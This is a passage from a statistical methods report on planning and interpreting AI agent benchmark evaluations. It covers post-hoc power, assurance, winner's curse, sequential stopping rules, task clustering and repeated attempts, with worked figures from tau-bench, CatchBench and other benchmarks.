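If a finished study fails to exclude the bar, the evaluator can put the observed gap into the formula and report the study's power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this practice "fundamentally flawed", though they describe a large literature that recommends it for interpreting inconclusive results. They do accept power calculations for planning an experiment. Goodman and Berlin had similarly argued to medical researchers in 1994 that confidence intervals are the right tool for interpreting a finished study.

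Zhao and colleagues agree, and decline to calculate the achieved power of their tau-bench comparisons because it would only restate the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true score were exactly at the pass threshold.

The p-value and the achieved power both depend only on the observed gap divided by its standard error. For "full" on complete runs, that ratio is about 1.25, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.21 and an achieved power of 24 percent. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an achieved power of 50 percent, so every inconclusive result has an achieved power below 50 percent. Calling such a study underpowered based on its achieved power therefore only repeats that it was inconclusive.

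Achieved power can also mislead people who take high power and an inconclusive result as evidence that the true score is close to the bar. If "full" had scored 0.690 instead of 0.665 with the same standard error, its achieved power would have been about 6 percent instead of 24. By their reasoning, 0.665 would be better evidence than 0.690 that the detector is close to 0.70, although 0.690 is closer.

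The projected count has the same weakness if anyone uses it to describe the existing sample. Its closed form can be rewritten as

N = N₀ × (1.96 / ratio)²

with the same ratio of gap to standard error. Anyone who knows the p-value and the present number of clusters can therefore work out the count without seeing the score or the bar. For example, Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, compared two memory systems for a coding agent on 60 tasks, with three runs of each. One system passed 95 of 180 runs and the other 89, with a p-value of 0.518, which Singh reports as a failure to find a difference and not as evidence of equality. From the p-value and the 60 tasks alone, the projected count is about 550 tasks, and 80 percent power would take about 1,130.

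So the count contains no information about the finished study beyond its p-value and size, but it can help plan the next study. According to *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas guide to statistical errors, power calculated from existing data may help to size a future study but cannot legitimately describe the study that supplied the data. Zhao and colleagues use their counts this way, as targets for future work.

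Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) similarly argues that people wrongly cite the famous objection against every use of observed effects, when it concerns the power of a single test calculated from its own result. It agrees that this calculation is often uninformative. A later post, Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), objects to treating power planned in advance as always desirable and power calculated afterwards as always suspect. This is a fair point about planning, because a study with 90 percent power for a guessed gap has no better foundation than one planned around the gap in the data.

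The *Common Misteaks* guide's second objection, which also applies to the projected count, is that power to detect the observed effect ignores whether that effect would matter. The count of 408 clusters is based on a gap of 0.035 only because the sample happened to produce that gap, and nobody has said that a detector 0.035 below the threshold is meaningfully worse than one at it. Multiplying the count by 2.04 raises the chance of success but does not address this objection.

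Zhao and colleagues also refuse to calculate a minimum detectable difference, because the calculation holds the sample fixed and solves for the effect. This seems too strict, since the minimum detectable difference depends on the standard error and not on the observed gap, so it doesn't restate the p-value. In the blog post *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, vgherard (2024) defends the measure as a decent heuristic for an inconclusive result but considers the confidence interval much better suited to the purpose.

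The tau-bench figures support that preference. With 165 clusters, the smallest gap that "full" would detect with 80 percent power is 0.079. The data are compatible with a larger gap, even though the study did not detect one, because the interval runs down to 0.607, which is 0.093 below the bar. The minimum detectable difference is useful before a study, when there is no interval yet.

### When the smallest important gap is hard to name

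Planning around a gap that matters requires someone to specify how large that gap is. This is sometimes possible for a pass rate. If a customer-service agent handles 1,000 requests a day, a pass rate 2 points lower means 20 more failures a day, and the company can estimate what they cost. It is harder for ROC-AUC, which describes how well a detector ranks pairs of runs, because a drop of 0.03 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of missed failures or false alarms.

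Published examples show how hard it is to choose a meaningful gap. Zhao and colleagues set 0.03 as the smallest worthwhile gain from dependency features, and they describe this as an editorial judgment. In the smartphone example, Hong and colleagues chose the bar of 0.755 to suit the 25 people they had left for the final test. They say so, and recommend basing such values on knowledge of the application. The risk in practice is that an evaluator with a fixed budget can always find a "meaningful" gap that the budget covers, and the calculation will look as principled as an honest one.

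The choice greatly affects the count. The table uses the standard error of "full" on complete runs, on the assumption that it would be about the same at other true scores.

| True gap from the bar | 50% power | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,269 | 2,593 | 3,471 |
| 0.03 | 564 | 1,152 | 1,543 |
| 0.05 | 203 | 415 | 555 |
| 0.10 | 51 | 104 | 139 |

Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80 percent power takes 415 clusters, almost the same as the projected count of 408. The published target is therefore a reasonable size for a planner who cares only about gaps of at least 0.05, although nobody chose it for that reason. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with the same power takes nearly three times as many clusters.

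An evaluator can avoid choosing a chance of success by planning for precision instead. The discussion at Gelman's *80 power lie* (2017) includes the suggestion that, for some studies, it may be more reasonable to think carefully about the typical error in that kind of data. An evaluator could decide how wide an interval would be tolerable, without predicting where the score will fall, and use enough clusters to reach that width. The 50 percent column already gives these counts, because the gap in each row equals the distance the interval extends on either side of the score. With 564 clusters, for example, it would extend 0.03 each way.

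If the evaluator cannot justify a particular gap or width, they can default to the observed gap, which comes from data and cannot be adjusted to fit the budget. The plan then depends on how close 0.665 is to the true score, and it could be far from it, since the existing interval runs from 0.607 to 0.719.

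## Allowing for error in the observed score

Either end of that interval can replace the observed score in the projection formula. Zhao and colleagues also give it as a distance from the bar, running from −0.093 to 0.019. If the true gap is −0.093, the projected count is

165 × (1.96 × 0.028 / 0.093)² ≈ 57

That is about a third of the clusters already in the sample. As the true score approaches the threshold, the number of clusters needed grows without limit, because no finite sample can separate a score from a threshold it equals. The number falls again as the true score rises above the threshold. If the true score is 0.019 above it, excluding the threshold takes about 1,380 clusters, and the result is a pass.

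The data behind the estimate of 408 clusters are therefore compatible with any count from 57 upward, and with either a pass or a fail. The count varies widely even away from the ends of the interval. Moving the gap by one standard error in each direction, to −0.063 and −0.007, gives counts of about 125 and 10,000.

The implied count has no upper limit for any inconclusive score, because the score's interval contains the bar and zero is therefore a plausible gap. If the interval only just excludes the bar, the count has an upper limit, but it can be very large. After three quarters of each run, the gap for "full" has an interval of −0.117 to −0.003, which implies counts from about 39 to nearly 60,000. The published count is 163.

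That range is too wide to plan a study around. A planner can instead weight each possible true score by its plausibility, then calculate the average probability that the confidence interval from a study of a given size will exclude the pass threshold.

### Averaging power over the plausible scores

*Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) defines assurance as the expected power of a test over a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible true value is before the new study begins. An ordinary power calculation assumes a single true value, which may be very unlikely to be right.

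Zhao and colleagues do not calculate assurance, but their published gap and standard error are enough to calculate it. The calculation below uses a normal model and a flat prior, under which every true gap is equally plausible before the first 165 clusters are observed. It gives the probability that 834 new clusters, the count for 80 percent power, will put the whole confidence interval below the pass threshold.

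1. After the first 165 clusters, the true gap has a normal distribution with mean −0.035 and standard deviation 0.028.
2. With 834 new clusters, the standard error is 0.028 × √(165/834), or about 0.0125.
3. The new observed gap can differ from −0.035 because the first estimate was wrong and because the new sample has an error of its own. The two variances add up, so its standard deviation is √(0.028² + 0.0125²), or about 0.0306.
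4. The interval lies wholly below the bar if the new observed gap is below −1.96 × 0.0125, or about −0.0244.
5. The probability of that is Φ((0.035 − 0.0244)/0.0306), or about 63 percent.

The study's nominal power was 80 percent, but its actual power was lower, because 17 of those percentage points depended on the true gap being exactly 0.035.

Micheloud and Held (2020), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, give the general formula, under the name predictive power. Let t be the observed gap divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign, and let c be the number of new clusters divided by the number of old ones. Then

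assurance = Φ((t√c − 1.96)/√(c + 1))

For "full", t is 1.25. As c grows, the assurance approaches Φ(1.25), about 89 percent, and adding clusters cannot raise it above that limit. Micheloud and Held write the same limit as 1 − p/2, where p is the two-sided p-value of the original result. The remaining 11 percent is the probability, under the flat prior, that the true score is above the bar, in which case the confidence interval from a very large study would lie entirely above the bar.

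| New clusters | Power if the true gap is −0.035 | Interval wholly below the bar | Wholly above | Contains the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 50% | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 834 | 80% | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 1,116 | 90% | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| 4,130 | over 99.9% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 89% | 11% | 0% |

The planner needs about 4,130 clusters to have 80 percent assurance that the interval will fall below the pass threshold, which is five times the number needed for 80 percent power. No number of clusters would give 90 percent assurance.

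Allowing for this error increases the required sample much less when the first result is convincing. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) compares the two methods for original results with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.05. If the original estimate is taken as the truth, a repeat study needs between 0.52 and 2 times the original sample for 80 percent power. Including the uncertainty in that estimate raises this to between 0.61 and 3.7 times. For "full", with a p-value of 0.21, the multiples are about 5 and 25. A cluster count based on the observed gap is therefore least reliable for the scores that most need a follow-up.

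The 63 percent also depends on what the planner calls a success. In *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials*, Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out that assurance includes studies that wrongly reject the null hypothesis, as well as studies that correctly reject it when the effect is too small to matter. They prefer to count a trial as successful only if it rejects the null hypothesis and the effect is relevant, though they concede that a company with a short-term interest in selling a drug might care only about the rejection.

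For "full", wrong exclusions contribute less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of excluding the pass threshold. If only a true shortfall of at least 0.03 matters, there is about a 53 percent chance that the shortfall is that large and that the confidence interval from 834 clusters excludes the threshold.

With 834 clusters, the power to exclude the bar from below varies widely around its average. It is under 50 percent for about 35 percent of the plausible true gaps, weighted by probability, and over 95 percent for another 36 percent. In *A Bayesian hierarchical push-forward method for cluster Randomized Controlled Trial power calculations*, Elliott, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend looking at the whole distribution of power. They developed their method for a trial of community health workers in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, where the effect of the intervention, the intracluster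 correlation and the dropout rate were all uncertain. They draw a plausible set of these values from earlier data, calculate the power, and repeat this many times.

A plan for a pass rate should also average over plausible values of the intracluster correlation, because a planner who averages only over the pass rate will still be too confident. With a bar of 70 percent, an observed score of 75 percent and four attempts per task, the projected count was 176 tasks for a correlation of 0.48. For correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, which are roughly what the published ClawsBench interval implies, the count rises to about 245 and 267 tasks.

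### The choice of prior

An obvious objection is that the planner can get almost any answer by changing the prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) argues that even the flat prior is very informative, because it puts most of its weight on large effects. Taken literally, it makes a gap of −5 as plausible as one of −0.05, although a gap of −5 would require a ROC-AUC below zero, which is impossible. The data rule out such extreme values, but the prior still affects how much a planner should trust an estimate of −0.035.

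Two alternatives show how much this matters for 834 new clusters. A planner might expect true scores to be close to the bar, with a standard deviation of 0.028. Combining that with the observed gap halves it to −0.0175, and the assurance drops from 63 percent to about 38. Another planner might note that the other four detectors average about 0.60 on complete tau-bench runs, and so expect a score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best estimate of the gap then moves to about −0.05, and the assurance rises to 83 percent. (This prior is generous with its evidence, because all five detectors were scored on the same runs and share some of their sampling error.)

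The second prior is easier to defend for a benchmark. In medicine and psychology, researchers usually shrink an estimate toward zero because many treatments have little or no effect. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) describes priors of this kind, including an adaptive version that shrinks weak results heavily and convincing ones hardly at all. But a gap of zero between a detector's score and the bar depends on where someone chose to put the bar. Setting it at 0.70 doesn't make true scores cluster there, so the scores of comparable systems are a better guide.

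Ordinary power calculations also involve a choice of prior. Micheloud and Held explain that planning on the observed effect amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on a single point. A planner who distrusts a prior spread over plausible values seems to have little reason to prefer one that treats a single value as certain.

The damage from a bad prior is also limited. In the approach that Kunzmann and colleagues review, the prior affects only the size of the study, and the final analysis is an ordinary confidence interval from the new data. An overly optimistic prior can leave the study inconclusive, and an overly pessimistic one can add unnecessary tasks, but neither changes the error rate of the verdict. It makes sense to calculate the assurance under two or three priors that informed people might hold. If one gives 38 percent and another gives 83 percent, learning more about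 comparable detectors may help more than adding another hundred tasks.

Kunzmann and colleagues also describe a way to use the prior without averaging. The planner decides which shortfalls matter and requires adequate power for most of them. Under the flat prior, with 0.03 as the smallest shortfall that matters, about 877 clusters give at least 80 percent power for 90 percent of the relevant shortfalls, again weighted by probability. With the same rounded inputs, guaranteeing that power for all of them takes about 1,128 clusters. The first design needs fewer clusters because it allows power below 80 percent when the true shortfall is just over 0.03.

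### Selected results and near misses

So far we have assumed that the observed gap is as likely to be too large as too small. That assumption fails when someone follows up a result because it looked striking. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually large partly by luck, so a repeat study tends to find a smaller gap. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a developer has five versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of exactly 70 percent, and tests each on its own 100 independent tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best of the five will be about 75 percent on average. If the developer uses that score to calculate how many tasks are needed for a confidence interval to exclude a 70 percent threshold, the calculation will assume a gap of about 5 points when the true gap is zero. If all five versions attempt the same tasks, their errors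 are partly correlated, so the best score overstates the true pass rate by less on average, but it still overstates it.

*A proposal for informative default priors* cites a large psychology project that repeated published studies and found effects averaging half the size of the originals. Based on replication results, it suggests dividing estimates by about 1.5 to 2. If the true gap is half the observed one, a study planned for 80 percent power has only about 29 percent and needs four times as many clusters to reach 80 percent. If the true gap is the observed one divided by 1.5, the study has 46 percent power.

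Micheloud and Held describe a simple correction that multiplies the observed effect by a factor between 0 and 1 before planning. The factor comes from earlier replications in the same field. *Predictive Power Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) extends this to studies with many tests by allowing a separate factor for each test. Agent evaluation has no comparable body of replications, so an evaluator who uses the factor of one half from psychology is guessing that it applies.

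For the two unresolved scores in CatchBench, it would probably be wrong to guess that the true gap is smaller than the observed one. They are the two highest of the twenty tau-bench scores, and they are unresolved because their gaps are small. If luck helped them to the top, their true scores are lower than 0.665 and 0.662, their true gaps are larger, and the projected counts of 410 and 434 are too high. This selection effect is likely to be modest, because "full" and "auditable" lead the other three detectors by more than 0.04 and much of the sampling error is common to all five. In general, a near miss can move either way on a new sample, so the planner has no reason to shrink its gap automatically.

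### Two pilot projections and their follow-ups

Projected counts are hard to check because evaluators rarely publish both the projection and the larger study that followed. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, supply two cases. To study whether a model's written reasoning reflects the calculation behind its answer, they change one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and check whether the model gives the correct new answer. Some researchers run such tests only on problems the model originally solved, so Pan and Pan measure how much this restriction raises the pass rate.

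Their results are differences between two groups of problems, not between a score and a pass threshold. But they projected a sample size from the difference they observed in a pilot of 100 problems, as an evaluator would from the gap between an observed score and the threshold.

| Model | Difference in the pilot of 100 | Projected size for 80% power | Larger run | Difference in the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
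| GLM-5.3 | +8.8 points | about 400 | 1,000 | +7.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +3.8 points | about 1,800 | 300 | +6.0 points |

The larger estimate shrank and the smaller one grew. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the projection would have discouraged a run of 300 problems, which had only about a 21 percent chance of a significant result if the true difference was 3.8 points. The run still gave a p-value of 0.046. If the true difference is 6.0 points, about 720 problems would be enough for 80 percent power, well under half the projected number.

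Both changes are well within sampling error. The 95 percent interval in the GLM-5.3 pilot ran from −1.5 to +19.1 points, and the estimate moved by only 1.4 points. Pan and Pan do not say whether the larger runs include the pilot problems. If they do, the two estimates for each model share data and would tend to agree. A third model, GLM-5.2, had a pilot difference of 1.6 points and a projected size of over 5,000 problems. Pan and Pan left it at 100, so its projection is untested. Two cases are too few to show how often pilot projections are wrong, but the second shows that a pilot can make a feasible study look infeasible.

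The closest example of a follow-up measured against a threshold is the smartphone test by Hong and colleagues. The gap fell from 0.031 in the pilot to 0.019 in the final test, which alone multiplies the required number of people by about 2.7.

### Adding tasks in stages

The number of clusters needed depends on the true score, which nobody knows. Instead of choosing a number in advance, an evaluator could add tasks in batches, recalculate the interval after each batch, and stop as soon as it excludes the pass threshold. This would save a lot of money if the true score is far from the threshold.

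An ordinary 95 percent interval has its stated error rate only when the sample size is fixed beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that coverage on benchmarks may fail when the evaluator decides when to stop based on the data. Each extra look is another chance for the interval to exclude the threshold by luck, and the evaluator stops if it does but runs another batch if it doesn't.

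Suppose the true score is exactly at the bar and the batches are equal in size. If the evaluator checks the interval once, the chance of wrongly excluding the bar is 5 percent. It rises to about 8 percent with two checks, 14 percent with five, 19 percent with ten and 25 percent with twenty. If the evaluator kept adding batches indefinitely, the interval would be certain to exclude the bar eventually. Half of these errors would be passes, so a developer who keeps adding tasks until the agent passes is more likely than with a single check to release an agent whose true score only equals the bar.

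Researchers do make this mistake, or at least leave it unaddressed. The Social Science Replication Project repeated 21 published experiments in two stages and could stop after the first stage if the result was significant. Micheloud and Held note that the project did not mention adjusting its significance threshold.

Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, limit the overall chance of a wrong exclusion by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance. To keep that chance at 5 percent over five equally spaced looks, the Pocock rule replaces 1.96 standard errors with about 2.41 at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule starts at about 4.56 and relaxes to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04.

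Micheloud and Held point out that even one interim look requires a larger maximum sample than a fixed-size study with the same power. For "full", if the true gap is −0.035 and the evaluator wants 80 percent power, the maximum rises from 834 clusters to about 1,025 under the Pocock rule, but only to about 857 under O'Brien–Fleming. Pocock makes it easier to stop early, so it suits an evaluator who thinks the true gap may be much larger than it looks. For a near miss, O'Brien–Fleming seems the better choice. Under either rule, the score from a study that stops early tends to exaggerate the gap, because the evaluator stopped when the gap looked large.

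A confidence sequence lets the evaluator look at the score after every task and stop for any reason, without scheduling the looks in advance. It is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true score. In one standard form, based on the normal distribution, the interval extends about 3.04 standard errors from the score at the sample size the evaluator tunes it for, and more at other sizes. Using 3.04 instead of 1.96 raises the projected count for "full" from 408 clusters to about 980, a large increase for flexibility that five planned looks would mostly provide.

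Several papers from 2026 apply confidence sequences to language models:

- *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses the past answers of other models to predict results on the same benchmark, and lets those predictions guide which questions to ask next. Its target is average accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, so it can cut the cost of running an existing test but does not show how many new tasks a wider claim would need.
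- *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the problem of a bar. It samples a model's answers to a prompt and stops when the interval for the rate of false answers falls wholly on one side of a tolerated rate.
- *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) carries the idea over to leaderboards.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian approach based on the stopping rule principle, which holds that conclusions from a prior and the data do not depend on why the researcher stopped collecting. This principle is consistent with the error rates above. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior is numerically almost the same as the ordinary one, so an evaluator who stops when it first excludes the threshold will wrongly exclude a true score at the threshold about as often. The Bayesian guarantee is about the probability of the true score given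 the data and the prior. Someone who must defend a release decision to outsiders will usually need the error rate as well.

An evaluator who can accept an inconclusive answer has a less demanding option. *Knowing When to Stop* also describes rules that stop once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. The width of an interval for a pass rate or ROC-AUC depends only slightly on which side of the threshold the score falls, so stopping based on width carries little risk that luck will determine the verdict.

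Interim looks can also save money by ending a study that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an evaluator plans 834 new clusters for "full" and finds a score of 0.685 after the first 417. If the true gap is still assumed to be −0.035, the chance of finishing with the interval below the bar is about 53 percent, which would justify continuing. Micheloud and Held recommend basing this decision on predictive power, which allows for error in the estimated gap. Predictive power is about 28 percent when calculated from the original result and the new data together, and 23 percent from the new data alone. Stopping at that point does not increase the chance of a wrong exclusion, because the evaluator stops without claiming that the interval excludes the bar.

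All of these methods need the tasks to arrive in random order. An evaluator who ran the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench before the 115 shop tasks could stop with a score that mostly reflected performance on airline tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that changes in the model during the evaluation can also invalidate a stopping decision. This is a risk when a company serves the model remotely and may update it between batches. The batches must also consist of complete task clusters, because rules such as the one in *Chance-Constrained Inference* assume independent samples.

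## What counts as one independent task

To use a stopping rule or any of the counts so far, the evaluator must know which results belong to the same cluster. For tau-bench, this report has treated each task and its four attempts as one cluster. But the 50 airline tasks also share one airline and its rules, and on other benchmarks several tasks come from one template or one software repository. The same results can contain hundreds of independent units or only a few, depending on how the evaluator groups them.

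### What a repeat of the study would draw anew

An evaluator can choose the unit by imagining that they repeat the study and asking which parts they would draw again and which they would keep. The parts they keep add no sampling error. The cluster is the largest block they would draw again as a whole.

*BountyBench* (2025) tests whether agents can detect, exploit and patch security flaws. It contains 40 flaws, called bounties, from 25 open-source repositories. Its bootstrap keeps the agents and types of task fixed, and resamples the repositories first and then the bounties within them. The same approach may work on two flaws in the same code, so 40 would overstate the number of independent units. For the same reason, adding 60 bounties from these repositories would narrow the confidence interval less than adding 60 from new ones.

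The second draw matters much less than the first. Redrawing whole repositories already captures the differences between their bounties, so drawing again within them counts part of that variation twice and makes the interval slightly too wide. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) uses the same two steps for models that control robots. It runs each condition from 200 starting states, and its bootstrap draws tasks first and then starting states within them, because starting states from the same task tend to give similar results.

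An experimental intervention can itself create clusters. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) transforms identifiers in three benchmarks of attacks on agents. It applies each transformation to a tool in one benchmark and to a test case in the other two, and it clusters the runs by tool or test case accordingly. A transformed identifier that confuses an agent may do so in every run that contains it.

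Grouping also depends on what the data files record. The result files for one of those three benchmarks have no task identifiers, so the study had to combine five task outcomes into each group. Zhao and colleagues left a collection of more than 12,000 agent traces out of CatchBench partly because the collection's documentation has no identifier to show which injected faults came from the same original run. Without one, they could not treat those faults as independent.

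Templates make it especially easy to inflate a task count. *IBBench-Light* (2026) has 12 base tasks with 12 variants of each, and it resamples the 12 bases rather than the 144 variants. If results from variants of the same base had a correlation of 0.5, the 144 records would carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and adding more variants of each base could not raise that number above 24.

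Several tasks can form one cluster when the agent does them together. AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an agent a workload of 10 or 20 tasks on one machine with limited memory. An agent that gets stuck on one task may never start several others, so the researchers resample whole workloads. The medium and heavy tiers each have 100 task slots, but the medium tier has ten clusters and the heavy tier five.

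For a claim about customer service in general, the independent unit would be the domain, because a repeat of the study would include new industries as well as new tasks. The two domains in tau-bench are too few to estimate how much industries differ. The intervals in CatchBench apply only to the current mix of airline and retail tasks and to the same four agent models. They don't account for a fifth model, whose failures might be easier or harder to detect.

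### When the grouping is too fine or too coarse

If the grouping is too fine, the calculated standard error is usually too small, so the evaluator plans for too few clusters and trusts an interval that is too narrow. The table below starts from Miller's 2024 ratios of clustered to naive standard error on three question-answering tests. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) allows the same comparison for agents. It gives each agent three attempts at each of 56 physics research projects and publishes two intervals per agent. One comes from resampling tasks, and the other is a naive interval that treats all 168 attempts as independent.

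| Test | Results per cluster | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Clusters needed ÷ naive count | Chance that the naive interval wrongly excludes the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 7% |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 30% |
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 52% |
| FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1.42 | 2.0 | 17% |
| FrontierPhysics, GPT-6 Astra (max) | 3 | 1.58 | 2.5 | 21% |

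For FrontierPhysics, the ratio compares the widths of the two intervals. The last two columns follow from the ratio, assuming roughly normal scores. The required number of clusters grows with the square of the ratio. The final column applies when the true score is exactly at the bar, where the interval should have a 5 percent chance of excluding the bar.

DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If every passage had the same number of questions, Miller's ratio would imply an intracluster correlation of about 0.54, and the 9,622 questions would carry as much information as roughly 1,030 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated every question as independent would then wrongly exclude the pass threshold more than half the time.

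On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4 percent of its attempts. Resampling tasks gives an interval of 17.9 to 36.9 percent, while the naive calculation gives about 20.7 to 34.1 percent. A hypothetical pass threshold of 20 percent is therefore excluded by the naive interval but not by the resampled one. If the score stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 92 tasks to exclude that threshold, but the naive calculation projects only about 46, fewer than the benchmark already has. The leaderboard shows the naive intervals, and the resampled ones are in an appendix.

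The size of the error also depends on the agent. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Sol both passed 14.3 percent of their attempts, so their naive intervals are identical. But Terra passed four tasks on all three attempts and 12 at least once, while Sol passed two on all three and 16 at least once. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.6 for Terra and about 0.3 for Sol, though both estimates are rough because each agent had only 24 passes.

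The same problem affects Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks with at least five attempts at each. A reanalysis that clustered its public results by task found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between attempts at the same task, and intervals about twice as wide as those that treat every attempt as independent. Of 325 pairs of agents, 23 percent had no detectable difference in score, which doesn't show that they are equally good. With five attempts per task, a pass rate of 65 percent and correlations in that range, the interval extends about 8 to 9 points on either side of the score, so it can't exclude a pass threshold closer than that.

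Grouping tasks too coarsely is safer than grouping them too finely. If the tasks are independent, combining them into larger groups does not bias the standard error much as long as many groups remain. With few groups, however, the standard error becomes unreliable. With five, it is typically off by about a third, and the projected count depends on its square. A bootstrap over five workloads also has only 126 distinct resamples, ignoring order. Zhu and colleagues describe their five-cluster intervals as "a coarse check rather than calibrated".

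An evaluator who is unsure which tasks are independent can calculate the confidence interval under several groupings. *2d-fet-bench* (2026) does this for 128 transistor-design tasks, some of which share a source image or a design specification. Grouping by specification gives 104 clusters, grouping by image gives 82, and grouping tasks linked by either gives 61. For one comparison between two agent set-ups, the interval for the difference in pass rate was −0.42 to 9.80 percentage points with each task as its own cluster and −0.95 to 10.33 with 61 clusters. Roughly halving the number of clusters widened the interval by only about a tenth.

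That reassuring result may not apply when a single score is compared with a fixed bar. Both set-ups attempted the same tasks, so much of the variation that related tasks share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The 61 clusters are also very unequal in size, and the largest contains 31 tasks, nearly a quarter of the benchmark. If results within each cluster were identical, the 61 clusters would provide no more information than about 14 equal ones. The number of independent clusters may also be lower than 61, because two source images could show the same physical specimen, and *2d-fet-bench* notes that ruling this out would require a check for duplicates.

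If two defensible groupings give very different cluster counts, planning with the coarser one is sensible, provided it has enough clusters for a usable standard error. An evaluator who plans by task and later finds that results depend on the repository will have spent the budget on tasks that add little information.

### Why repeated attempts cannot replace tasks

Running an agent again is usually much cheaper than writing another task, so an evaluator may try to narrow the interval with more attempts. For an observed pass rate of 75 percent, a bar of 70 percent and the correlation of 0.48 from the ClawsBench pilot, the projected number of tasks with m attempts each is

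N = 288 × (0.48 + 0.52/m)

As m grows, the 0.52/m shrinks but the 0.48 remains. The table gives combinations that would just exclude the bar.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 289 | 1 | 289 |
| 176 | 4 | 704 |
| 150 | 13 | 1,950 |
| 140 | 89 | 12,460 |
| 138 or fewer | No number is enough | — |

Even with unlimited attempts at each task, the evaluator needs 139 tasks. If they wrongly treated four attempts at a task as four independent results, they would calculate that 73 tasks were enough. With 73 tasks, they would report an interval of 5 points on either side of the score, when the correct margin is 7.8 points. If the true pass rate were exactly at the 70 percent bar, this mistake would raise the chance of wrongly excluding the bar from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

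Making the agent less random does not avoid the limit. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, it always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and always incorrectly where it was below. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one attempt per question is no more precise than before, and further attempts no longer improve it.

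Up to a point, repeated attempts are still worth buying. If tasks and attempts each have a fixed price, the cheapest number of attempts per task is

m = √((cost of a task / cost of an attempt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Bandi and colleagues report that each task in MCP-Atlas took an average of 4.6 hours of expert labour to write, verify and document. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $230 per task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a median cost of $0.44 for running an agent on one of tau-bench's airline tasks. With these costs and a correlation of 0.48, the cheapest design has about 24 attempts per task.

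For the 75 percent example, the total cost would be about $66,600 with one attempt per task, $40,800 with four and $34,900 with 24. Most of the saving comes from the first few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark where the median cost is $3.26 per task, the cheapest design uses only about nine attempts per task. An evaluator who already has enough tasks pays only for attempts, so one attempt at each of 289 tasks would be the cheapest design in the table.

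### This set of tasks, or tasks like these

Repeated attempts are all an evaluator needs to measure how much an agent's pass rate varies between runs on a fixed set of tasks. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) test coding agents on 101 bug fixes in AL, the programming language of a Microsoft business product. They run the whole set five times and resample the five overall pass rates to get an interval. Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, averages 68.5 percent, with an interval of 65.7 to 71.3. Sun and Hansen state that this interval reflects variation between runs on the same tasks.

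A confidence interval for the whole population of similar tasks would be much wider than the published one. The same agent solved 50 of the 101 tasks in all five runs. That count and the average score together put upper and lower bounds on how much the tasks differ, so resampling tasks would give an interval extending somewhere between about 6 and 8 points on either side, compared with 2.8 in the published result. A pass threshold of 65 percent would be outside the published interval but inside the wider one. Both intervals would be correct, since the published one applies only to these 101 tasks.

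The fixed-set interval suits a developer checking whether an update has made an agent worse on an established test, or a contract that names a particular set of tasks. Adding clusters is pointless in these cases, because more runs can narrow the interval as far as the evaluator likes. But readers may mistake 65.7 to 71.3 for an estimate of how well the agent programs in AL generally, when another 101 bug fixes could easily give a score outside that range.

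A customer with different tasks needs the population interval, but that interval assumes the benchmark's tasks were drawn at random from a population, which is rarely true. Miller's population is explicitly hypothetical, and most authors choose or write their tasks. *IBBench-Light* says that its designed samples "do not support population coverage claims". *2d-fet-bench* uses resampling only to show how the results respond to the mix of tasks.

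At a minimum, the interval seems to show how much the score depends on the particular tasks in the benchmark, which an evaluator should know before comparing the score with a pass threshold. A claim about future tasks also requires a task-creation process that someone could repeat with the same sources, instructions and acceptance checks. The claim then applies to the tasks that process would produce, which may be a much narrower population than all customer service or programming tasks.

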